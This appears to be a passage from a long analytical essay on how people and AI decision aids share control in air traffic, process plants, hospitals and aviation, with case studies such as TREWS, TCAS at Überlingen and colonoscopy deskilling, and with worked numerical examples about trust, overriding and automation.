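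Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solution when the program proposed another. This could be the study's most important observation, but the researchers could not determine whether the doubt was justified, because they had no cases in which they knew that the program's solution was worse than the controller's.

### Advice in the controller's own style

The experts also complained that the program did not solve conflicts the way they would. For example, they try to share the inconvenience among several flights, which the program did not fully take into account. Some wanted a tool that would learn their personal style.

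MAHALO, a European research project on air traffic control, examined whether controllers need a system that resolves conflicts as they would, a system that explains its solutions, or both. The project trained models on controllers' own solutions, then ran simulations that varied how closely the advice matched the controller's style and how much explanation the display gave.

Explaining a system's advice and designing the system to imitate the controller partly substitute for each other. Cartocci and colleagues describe a study by Fennedy's team in which controllers found explanations most valuable when the advice conflicted with their own judgment or when they had to document a decision. When the advice was what they expected, they often didn't need an explanation. A system that imitates the controller will surprise her less often, so she will probably ask for fewer explanations.

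But she may accept such advice for the wrong reason. Suppose she chooses a poor solution in 5 of every 100 conflicts. A perfect copy of her would recommend the same five poor solutions, and she would accept all 100 recommendations. A system that is equally good but makes its mistakes independently would be far more useful to her, although she would like it less. It would disagree with her in nine or ten cases, and she would be wrong in about half of them.

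A system that copies a controller's decisions can also copy her mistakes, so its agreement with her is not an independent check. A designer could avoid this by calculating safety independently and using the controller's style only to choose between equally safe solutions. Many conflicts have several safe solutions, and there is no reason to irritate her with one she would never choose. Researchers would still need to count how often she accepted bad advice, since she would also be likely to accept advice that repeated her own mistakes.

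### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In process plants, the best-documented recent experiment compares four kinds of control room. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe how they built a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, with three screens and 80 possible alarms. They divided 92 people equally into four groups:

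| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The AI detected faults early, showed participants what could happen next and recommended a few steps suited to the situation. Participants who had the AI could also open the full procedures.

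Very few of the participants were professional operators. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and they had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant. They knew far more about reactors than the public does, but they had not spent years on shift forming habits that a new display could disrupt.

Every participant worked through three scenarios in the same order, from easiest to hardest. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague on site was supposed to have repaired the cooling.

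### Faster in the easy cases

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 87 people with usable data. In the first two scenarios, people with AI support reacted much sooner than those with only on-screen procedures. Their tank pressure also returned to normal sooner, and they had fewer alarms to deal with. These differences are too large to attribute to chance.

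However, the AI group had a head start, because the AI warned them about the fault early and the researchers timed everyone from the moment it began. Some of the gain therefore came from hearing about the problem sooner. An early warning is valuable in a plant, but this gain doesn't show that the advice helped people understand the problem. The AI group's better "overall performance" adds little evidence, because in these two scenarios the rating was based on recovery time.

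In the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but showed no other clear difference. It may have kept the reactor under control for less time, although that result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). The AI did not significantly reduce the error rate in any scenario. Hardly anyone failed the first scenario, so there was little room for improvement, but most people failed the third.

Colouring the alarms by priority seems to have helped more in the flood, when it mattered. People with coloured alarms kept the reactor going longer than those with white ones (*p* = 0.002) and had a lower error rate (*p* = 0.034). Both groups had about the same number of alarms, so the colours must have helped people choose which alarm to deal with first. With nearly a hundred comparisons in the study, about five would reach the usual 5% level by chance alone, so the error rate is the weaker result.

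Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to predict whether a person would succeed. Their estimates for the alarm flood point in opposite directions:

| Chance of success in the alarm flood | White alarms | Coloured alarms, paper | Coloured alarms, screen | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

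Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Here it treated the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single weight, which assumes that every added form of support changes the odds in the same direction. If the on-screen procedures or the AI had made people perform worse, the model would probably have missed it. The Bayesian network treated the four groups as separate categories, so its figures are probably closer to what happened.

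The network's estimates amount to about 12 successes among 23 people with coloured alarms and paper, and six or seven among 21 with the AI. That gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the AI is harmful. The experiment gives good evidence that this AI saved time on simple faults, but almost none about whether it helps or hurts in a flood of alarms.

The study also can't show what the explanations contributed, because the AI group received the early warning, the consequences and the recommended steps together, and no group received the recommendations alone. Only the AI group answered questions about trust in the AI, because the other groups didn't use it.

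### What predicted a correct response

The experiment's second aim was to find out whether an operator's difficulty can be detected from records the plant's control system already keeps, such as which alarms the operator acknowledges and which displays they open. Eye trackers and brain-recording devices can detect it in a laboratory, but few operators would want to wear them on every shift.

Amazu and colleagues used mutual information to rank these records. It measures how much less uncertain one is about an outcome *Y* after learning a fact *X*:

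*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*),

where *H* stands for uncertainty. A value of zero means that the fact is useless for predicting the outcome.

| What the system recorded | Information about whether the person failed |
|---|---|
| Number of alarms activated | 0.26 |
| Which scenario it was | 0.20 |
| Alarms acknowledged | 0.08 |
| Displays opened | 0.05 |
| Response time | 0.04 |
| Which group the person was in | 0.01 |

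Reaction time is missing because it did not help predict failure. People who took their first action sooner were apparently no more likely to end up with a safe plant. This changes how the AI's benefit should be interpreted, since faster reaction was one of its clearest effects.

The number of alarms was the strongest predictor of failure, but the researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario. Mistakes set off further alarms, so this total is partly a result of failure. To be useful as a warning, the count would have to predict failure early, for example after three minutes.

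Response time has a different problem, which is that its meaning changed between scenarios. In the first two, it was how long people took to make the right adjustment, so shorter was better, but in the flood it was how long they kept the reactor under control, so longer was better. The regression treated both as a single measure, and in it people with longer times failed less often. A plant manager could easily misread this as evidence that operators should slow down.

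The number of alarms a person acknowledges is also ambiguous. Amazu and colleagues suggest that a person who acknowledges many alarms may have lost track of the critical one, but during the alarm flood, people with coloured alarms acknowledged more alarms and failed less often than people with white alarms.

Overall, the Bayesian network predicted success or failure correctly 89.5% of the time. Based on the success rates in each scenario, someone who always predicted failure in the flood and success in the other two would be right about 82% of the time. Data on the operators' behaviour therefore improved the predictions, but much of the accuracy came from knowing which scenario was hard. That information wouldn't be available in a real plant at the start of an upset.

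Self-rated situational awareness was a strong predictor once questionnaires were added to the regression. But people filled in the questionnaire after each scenario, when many would have known how it had gone, and someone who has just overheated a reactor is unlikely to report having understood the situation well. During the scenarios, the researchers also asked people which alarm to check first and why. The equivalent question for the AI group was about the AI's suggestion, so comparing the answers can't show whether the AI made people less aware of the plant itself.

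### A sepsis alert in five hospitals

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, has been studied with staff treating real patients. Like the Epic sepsis model, it monitors patients' records and warns staff. It also shows clinicians why it flagged a patient and prompts them to confirm or dismiss the alert, so there is a record of what they decided and when.

Adams and colleagues published a prospective study of TREWS in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they started antibiotics. It compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for symptoms and severity of illness. These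 patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

In a companion study, clinicians evaluated 89% of the TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. That response rate is high for a hospital alert and suggests that staff did not routinely ignore the system. They also rejected most of the alerts they evaluated, which at least shows that they weren't confirming them automatically.

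All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they didn't. It doesn't show that the alert saved lives. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they probably found this easier for some patients than for others.

Suppose an alert has no effect at all, and there are two kinds of patient. In 600 patients the signs of sepsis are obvious, and 10% die. In another 600 the signs are unclear, and 20% die because the diagnosis is harder. Clinicians promptly confirm two-thirds of the obvious cases and one-third of the unclear ones:

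| | Obvious cases | Unclear cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Confirmed late or never | 200 | 400 | 100 | 16.7% |

Mortality is 3.3 points lower after prompt confirmation, the same gap as in the study, even though neither the alert nor the confirmation had any effect. The gap arises because the group with prompt confirmation contains more of the patients who were easier to treat.

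Adams and colleagues adjusted for symptoms and severity rather than comparing only raw death rates like these. If hospital records show which cases were obvious and which were unclear, researchers can compare similar patients. In this example, the difference between the groups then disappears, because 10% of the obvious cases and 20% of the unclear ones die in both groups. Adjustment works only for differences that appear in the records. The records may not show that a doctor recognised sepsis from how a patient looked or from something a relative said, or that a busy night delayed both the confirmation and the treatment.

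The bias could also understate the benefit of prompt confirmation, because clinicians may hurry to the patients who look worst. The adjusted result is a reasonable sign that TREWS helped, but the true effect could be smaller or larger than 3.3 points.

Even if prompt confirmation did save lives, the alert itself may not have helped. A doctor who was already worried about a patient might confirm the alert and order antibiotics within minutes, but she might have ordered them just as soon without it. To measure the alert's effect, a hospital would have to run it silently for some patients, recording the alerts without showing them, and compare the outcomes. Introducing the alert ward by ward in random order would be easier to defend ethically, since every ward would eventually get it.

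These results don't separate the effect of the alert from the effect of its explanation, because everyone who opened an alert could see the reasons for it. A clinician may have confirmed an alert because of those reasons, because earlier alerts had been right, or because she had just examined the patient and agreed, and the record would look the same in each case.

### What intensive-care staff want from a reason

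Clinicians can at least say in interviews which of these they think matters. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The clinicians saw a desktop prototype that warned of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each alert came with two lists of the three main reasons for it, each produced by a different post hoc method.

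The lists sometimes disagreed. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's own alarm was at the top of the first list and missing from the second. Most of the clinicians did not mind this much, as long as the prediction was right. They said they would examine the patient either way, and some pointed out that doctors often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. But three warned that ambiguous reasons could confuse them.

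That tolerance is sensible if the alert only sends a nurse to the bedside, but riskier if the reason also determines what she checks there. She may visit the patient whether the reason is "respiratory rate" or "length of stay", but she learns almost nothing from the latter about what to look for. Several of the clinicians made the same point when they asked for trends in vital signs instead of routine facts about the admission.

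The interviews used only correct predictions, so they could not test whether a believable explanation would lead clinicians to accept a wrong alert, which is the mistake that matters most. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said that they trust a system more when its reasoning matches their own. This could make them easier to mislead, because they would be less likely to question a reason they already had in mind.

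Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first use a system, and less as they gain experience with it. This is plausible, but the study did not follow anyone over time, so the clinicians were predicting how their trust would develop. None of the 14 had used AI-based decision support. Eleven had used other kinds, and three worked with paper charts.

The claim combines clinical experience with experience of the particular system, which even a senior doctor lacks when an alert is new. Some participants thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, although only two of the 14 raised this when discussing who needs them. Eleven said that repeated use, consistent performance and seeing how patients fared would shape their trust.

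A senior clinician who is new to the system may need the explanation more than a junior colleague who has used it for a year. The junior colleague also knows less, so is less able to spot a bad reason. If hospitals gave detailed explanations mainly to their least experienced staff, as some clinicians suggested, those explanations would go mostly to the people least able to judge them.

### Accuracy, familiarity or explanation

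Six of the 14 clinicians said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". Nine wanted evidence that the system worked, preferably from hospitals like their own. The controllers in Toulouse, by contrast, blamed their limited trust on too little training and transparency, and the experts among them wanted more explanation before they would rely on the tool. The controllers had used it for less than an hour and a half and had no record of its accuracy.

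This difference would make sense if operators use explanations partly as a substitute for a track record. An operator needs to learn the outcome of about 40 cases to be fairly confident that a system is right 80% of the time and not 60%. At one such case a week, that takes most of a year. Until then, she has to rely on what others tell her about the system and on whether its reasons make sense.

Accuracy and familiarity are harder to separate. People who have used an accurate system for months may trust it because it has usually been right or simply because they are used to it. Researchers can distinguish these reasons only if the system performs badly or gets worse. The crew of the Royal Majesty, for instance, kept relying on a familiar system after it had malfunctioned. The Australian interviews cannot show whether an experienced nurse who no longer reads the explanations would notice a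 similar decline.

An operator who stops reading the explanations might have learned which alerts to doubt, so she no longer needs an explanation every time. But she might instead have grown used to agreeing with the alerts, in which case she needs the explanations more than before.

To test whether experienced nurses still need reasons with their alerts, a hospital could give half of its nurses alerts with reasons and the other half the same alerts without them. After six months, it would remove the reasons for some nurses in the first group and add them for some in the second. In training sessions, all the nurses would also judge a set of old alerts, including wrong alerts with convincing reasons and correct ones with strange reasons. If nurses who lost the reasons still rejected wrong alerts as often as before, their experience had made the reasons unnecessary. If they accepted more wrong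 alerts, the reasons had still been helping them, even those who said they no longer read them.

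## When the machine should act without waiting

Decision support relies on the operator having time to decide and deciding at least as well as the machine. If either condition is not met, waiting for her can cause harm, even when the explanation is good.

### Thirty-five seconds to a collision

The grid operator had 25 minutes to notice, read and check her alert before she had to act, whereas pilots of two airliners on a collision course have about half a minute.

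Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates how soon each one will be at its closest. According to guidance from the American aviation regulator (FAA, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2024), TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger remains 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. This command is officially called a "resolution advisory", but pilots have to follow it in almost all cases.

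Suppose a pilot at cruising height receives a command to climb when the other aircraft is 35 seconds from passing. The FAA expects her to react within five seconds. She then needs about three seconds to reach the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If she first asks the controller whether the command is right, the question and the answer might take eight seconds each.

| | Climb at once | Ask the controller first |
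|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 5 s | 5 s |
| Question and answer | None | 16 s |
| Time left to climb | 30 s | 14 s |
| Height gained | About 710 feet | About 310 feet |
| Height gained at low altitude, with a 15-second warning | About 210 feet | None |

If the pilot asks the controller first, she gives up more than half the height, and near the ground she runs out of time before she gets an answer. Asking is also a poor check. The FAA notes that controllers may have older altitude data than TCAS and don't know about the command unless the crew tells them. Looking out of the window isn't much better, because the aircraft she sees may not be the one that triggered the command.

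Reading a written reason would use up seconds the pilots need to respond. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, instead gives them most of its evidence beforehand. At cruising height, they hear "traffic" about 13 seconds before any command, and a display shows the other aircraft's position and relative height.

### Shutdowns and pull-ups

Process plants use automatic shutdown systems, called trips, for dangers that develop faster than an operator can respond. The compressor might have a trip that cuts the power when vibration reaches a level that could wreck the machine within seconds. The AI alert comes hours earlier, leaving time to send a technician, so the plant can use both.

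A typical trip compares three sensor readings with a fixed limit and acts if at least two exceed it. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of reading falsely high. A trip with one sensor would then have a 1% chance of shutting down a healthy machine, while a trip that needs two out of three would have about a 0.03% chance. The same arithmetic applies to missing a real danger, but it assumes that the sensors fail independently, which three sensors on one blocked pipe would not. An operator who saw only these three readings could do little except apply the same rule more slowly.

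A fighter pilot may be unable to respond at all. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says that hard manoeuvres can make pilots faint or lose their sense of direction, and that a pilot may also fixate on a target. The US Air Force's F-16s have software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the software with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's page, *Auto GCAS*, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

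The pilots' blog Fighter Sweep describes one such case, in which an F-16 pilot was unconscious and could not have used an explanation. The aircraft would have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. The software began the recovery at 8,760 feet, with the aircraft at 652 knots.

According to the laboratory, flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of the deaths. But the 98% is the developer's own estimate, and some of the pilots counted as saved might have recovered by themselves.

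### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
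| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS tells it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
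| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The two TCAS commands were compatible because the onboard systems coordinate by radio, so once one selects a direction, the other selects the opposite. The Tupolev's crew did not take this into account. When the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

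The crew had some reason to believe the controller. He had spoken first, and they were already descending. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, although it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. They had completed TCAS training but couldn't practise in a simulator, because the airline's simulators didn't have the equipment. The BFU believes they would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't already told them to descend.

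The controller knew less than they assumed. He was working two desks alone while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years, and was mostly occupied with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had removed the visual collision warning from his screen and cut his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own warning system had detected the conflict about two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to reach him by phone.

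BFU concludes that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. A blog article, MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, quotes another passage of BFU's report, which states that the collision would not have occurred if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Either source of instructions would therefore have been enough alone. The crews died because they had two sources and no clear rule about which took priority.

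### Which instruction comes first

A similar conflict had already caused a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that injured passengers and crew. In August 2002 the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, wrote to governments about the danger of manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command (ICAO, 2002). ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that the command comes first because a controller may not know about it and may contradict it.

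Under the amended procedure published by ICAO (2003), pilots must follow the command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard the command if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground take precedence. The FAA also makes an exception when the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

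The pilot still flies the manoeuvre, but for those few seconds she has almost no say in choosing it. Some autopilots now fly it by default, while the pilot monitors the response and can veto it by disconnecting the autopilot if the response is wrong.

BFU also recommended in 2004 that ICAO develop a way to transmit the commands automatically to controllers. Twenty years later, according to FAA guidance, controllers still didn't receive them automatically. Giving one system priority is much safer if everyone else who issues instructions knows when it has taken over.

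### When the AI is the better judge

The second argument against decision support applies even when the operator has plenty of time. If the AI is more accurate than she is, her corrections may introduce more mistakes than they remove.

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the operator in 80, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 26 cases, of which the AI is right in 18 and the operator in 8. If the operator can't tell which 8 those are and overrules the AI in a random half of the 26, she corrects four mistakes on average and makes nine new ones. Together they get 85 cases right, five fewer than the AI alone.

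This is consistent with the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team, in which such pairs did worse on average than the AI alone. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives an example from lung cancer scans, where experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI 80%. The article suggests that people override good advice because they underestimate the AI, trust human judgment more, and feel that whoever is responsible for a decision should contribute to it.

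A better display can't easily remove that last motive. A company gives an operator conflicting expectations when it tells her she is responsible but expects her to agree with the machine every time.

In-Mind still rejects removing people and proposes letting the AI decide only the cases in which it is confident. Suppose the AI is confident in 80 of 100 cases and gets 76 of them right, but gets only 14 of the other 20 right. The operator is right 80% of the time in both groups. If she decides only the 20 uncertain cases, she gets 16 right. Together they get 92 right, compared with 90 for the AI alone and 80 for the operator alone, and she never has to judge whether to overrule the AI. However, this approach depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated, and nobody sees its four confident mistakes before they take effect.

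### Predicting when the machine will fail

A common compromise lets the AI act while a person supervises and steps in before it makes a mistake. This works only if the person can tell when the AI is about to fail, which Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested in *Human control redressed*.

Their 119 participants, students in Switzerland, first played 30 rounds of a computer game in which they had to land a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human player, and predicted whether each would succeed. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often. These are the results for people who knew which of the two was flying:

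| Correct predictions | AI flying | Human flying |
|---|---|---|
| When the landing succeeded | 62% | 70% |
| When the landing failed | 54% | 66% |

Participants correctly predicted the outcome of about 59% of the AI's landings and 68% of the humans' landings. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, someone who always predicted success would have done about as well as the participants did with the AI. A second group, who did not know who was flying, showed a similar gap, so prejudice against machines can't explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the way the AI flew. It often came down outside the flags and slid along the ground between them, while human pilots tended to steady the ship above the target first.

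The participants also did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who were better at landing the ship themselves were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

In practice, a supervisor would usually watch an AI that rarely fails, which makes her task harder. If an AI failed in 10 of 1,000 landings and these rates held, she would predict about five of the failures but also expect about 380 good landings to fail. Taking over each time would make no sense, and she would probably soon stop doing it.

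The participants were beginners, though, who landed successfully in only about one round in ten. They got no feedback on their predictions, had no explanations or instruments, and never took control. A pilot who has watched the same autopilot for years should do better. The study gives good reason to test supervisors before relying on them, but it can't show that professional supervision fails.

The case for autonomy with a human safeguard is weaker if people can't predict the AI's failures. The safeguard may then do little in practice, so the AI has to be safe enough without it.

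### What a trip has that a learned model lacks

The success of trips and TCAS is weak evidence for letting a learned model act alone. Most automatic safety systems respond in one narrow way to a few measured quantities, and engineers can specify the right response in advance. A pressure trip operates a valve when the pressure passes a set limit, but nobody has a comparable rule for deciding which patients have sepsis.

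A machine that acts without waiting doesn't strictly have to be simple. The FAA describes a newer collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa, that looks up the penalty for each possible action in a table calculated in advance and allows for sensor errors and for uncertainty about what the other pilot will do. No pilot could read such a table, but it doesn't change in flight, so engineers can test it beforehand. As an illustration, a computer can work through the roughly 310 million combinations of five quantities with 50 levels each, but not the 10³⁰ combinations of thirty compressor sensors with only ten levels each.

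Even narrow systems have had faults that became clear only in service. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the version now mandatory in Europe, reports that the previous version sometimes failed to reverse its command when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. This could happen when one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, as at Überlingen. Pilots also misunderstood the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it. Version 7.1 replaced that command with "level off, level off".

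High average accuracy can also hide rare but severe errors. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 decisions, and 50 are mistakes that each cause one unit of damage. An AI makes only 20 mistakes in the same decisions, but 19 cause one unit each and one causes 100. The AI is more accurate but does 119 units of damage, more than twice as much as the operator.

Such errors are hard to rule out by testing. If a system makes no severe error in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. The compressor produces 95 real alerts in nearly two years, so a perfect record would show only that the rate is probably below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the plant fits a new type of bearing, the model may give wrong answers with high confidence,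 while a technician who installed the bearing knows that the old records no longer apply.

Someone also has to take over where the automation stops. After TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the pilots have to return to their assigned altitude and tell the controller. After a plant trips, operators have to find out what went wrong and restart it safely. An AI that handles all the routine cases leaves the operator with the hardest ones and less practice for them. The operator in the example above was right in 80% of the uncertain cases, but that might not last if she never saw an ordinary one. A company that automates the routine cases therefore has to pay for simulator time.

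### Choosing who acts

The right arrangement depends mainly on how much time there is, what the operator can find out, and what happens if nobody answers:

| Arrangement | When it is defensible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert or recommendation | There is time to check, and the operator has information the machine lacks | Overload forecast on the grid |
| Default action with veto | Failing to act is the worse mistake, the action is safe and reversible, and the countdown allows a proper check | Compressor shutdown after an hour |
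| Command the operator must follow | There is no time to check, but she may have to handle a more urgent danger | TCAS |
| Automatic action | People may be too slow or unable to respond, and engineers have verified a narrow function | Plant trip |

The F-16 system falls between two rows. It needs no action from the pilot, but he can override it, according to Defence Blog. A pilot who is awake and knows why the aircraft is low can use the override. Otherwise, the system protects him by acting on its own.

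When an operator can veto the machine's action but doesn't respond, the machine should act at the same threshold she would use, because the consequences of each mistake are the same as when she decides. A compressor alert at 4.5% is above the 2% threshold, so an unanswered alert should lead to a shutdown.

Suppose the operator checks 80% of the compressor's alerts in time and is too busy to answer the rest. If the machine waits for her, the total cost is about 1,774 units. If it shuts the compressor down after an hour unless she stops it, the total is about 1,224. She may become less diligent once she knows the machine will act without her, but automatic shutdown would become the more expensive arrangement only if she checked fewer than a quarter of the alerts.

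Automatic shutdown works here because a spare compressor makes stopping safe. Disconnecting a power line, however, can overload its neighbours, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In such cases the designer has to find a limited first step that is safe in nearly all conditions, such as starting a battery while the grid operator decides whether to move generation. The technician also needs enough time to use the veto. If reaching the compressor takes ten minutes, a sixty-second countdown is too short for the technician to check it and intervene.

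A learned model that decides routine cases alone needs further safeguards. The company should have enough cases with known outcomes to check whether the model's confidence is justified, keep individual mistakes small or reversible, and send a random sample of the model's confident decisions to reviewers who haven't seen its answers. The company also needs a rule for withdrawing the model's authority to act alone when conditions change, such as when a plant fits new bearings.

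## What keeps the human decision real

If an operator approves whatever the system recommends because she has no practical way to do anything else, the system is in effect making the decisions, even if the company formally leaves every one to her. Her approval only adds a short delay and puts her name in the log. Nobody can tell from an ordinary record whether she thought about the recommendation or approved it for lack of an alternative.

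### How approval becomes a formality

Too many alerts are probably the most common reason the human decision becomes a formality. A plant that runs the compressor model on a hundred machines gets about 150 alerts in a twelve-hour shift. If the operator can spend half the shift on them and a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 36. She has to answer the other 114 or so with a click, and the log will record those as human decisions too. On average, they include about five of the shift's seven real faults.

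Extra time helps an operator only if she has independent data to check the alert against. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration readings and their own senses.

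Incentives can have the same effect as overload. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong in a given case, *B*_overrule the trouble an operator gets into for overruling correct advice, and *B*_follow the trouble for following wrong advice. If she considers only her own position, she should overrule when

*q* > *B*_overrule / (*B*_overrule + *B*_follow).

Suppose a mistaken override and a mistaken acceptance harm the plant equally. The plant would then want the operator to overrule the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But if a mistaken override brings her nine times as much trouble as a mistaken acceptance, her own threshold is 90%, and she will not overrule when she puts the chance of an error between 50% and 90%. If the company investigates only overrides and blames the software for every mistaken acceptance, *B*_follow, the trouble a mistaken acceptance brings her, is close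 to zero, and it is almost never in her interest to overrule.

A form that requires a written justification to reject advice but only a single click to accept it pushes operators toward accepting it, especially on a busy night, even if no one intended that.

### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

Operators who have the time, data and freedom to overrule the machine also need the skill to see when it is wrong, and they may lose that skill if the machine does most of the work. The most discussed recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected polyps on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel.

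After the software arrived, doctors used it in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before with those from the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
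|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of its earlier level. Adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

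The design leaves room for other explanations, though. The study is observational and has no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter would look like an effect of AI. For example, the centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the three months after the software was introduced, 74% more than in the three months before, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. The last row of the table also shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain this, but so could a group of patients with fewer adenomas.

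Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have grown used to the software prompting them, and searched the screen less actively when it was off. Such a habit might reverse within days, whereas lost skill would need retraining. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its follow-up was too short to show whether the rate recovered. It gives hospitals good reason to measure unaided performance, but is weaker evidence of how much performance declines or why.

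European aviation professionals surveyed by EASA (2025) were also concerned that people's knowledge and abilities could fade if AI took over tasks. Their average acceptance across eight imagined uses of AI was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. These are opinions, not measurements, but pilots have worked with capable automation for longer than most professions have.

### Who gets the blame

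An operator who approves by default still carries the responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

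One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. The light on the operators' panel showed that the control system had ordered the valve to close, not that it had closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled an aircraft they had seldom had to fly by hand at that altitude. Both crews made mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to the design that had made them likely.

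She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. Blame doesn't always stop at the person closest to the accident. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, of negligent homicide.

Her argument is most useful as a warning about rules that require a human decision. Such a rule always identifies someone to hold responsible, but if the company gives that person 150 alerts and time for only 36, they lack the control that would make holding them responsible fair. An investigator can test for this by asking how many seconds the operator had, what information she had that the machine lacked, and what would have happened to her if she had refused. If she had five seconds, no extra information, and would have faced a disciplinary interview for refusing, the decision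 belonged to whoever set up the job.

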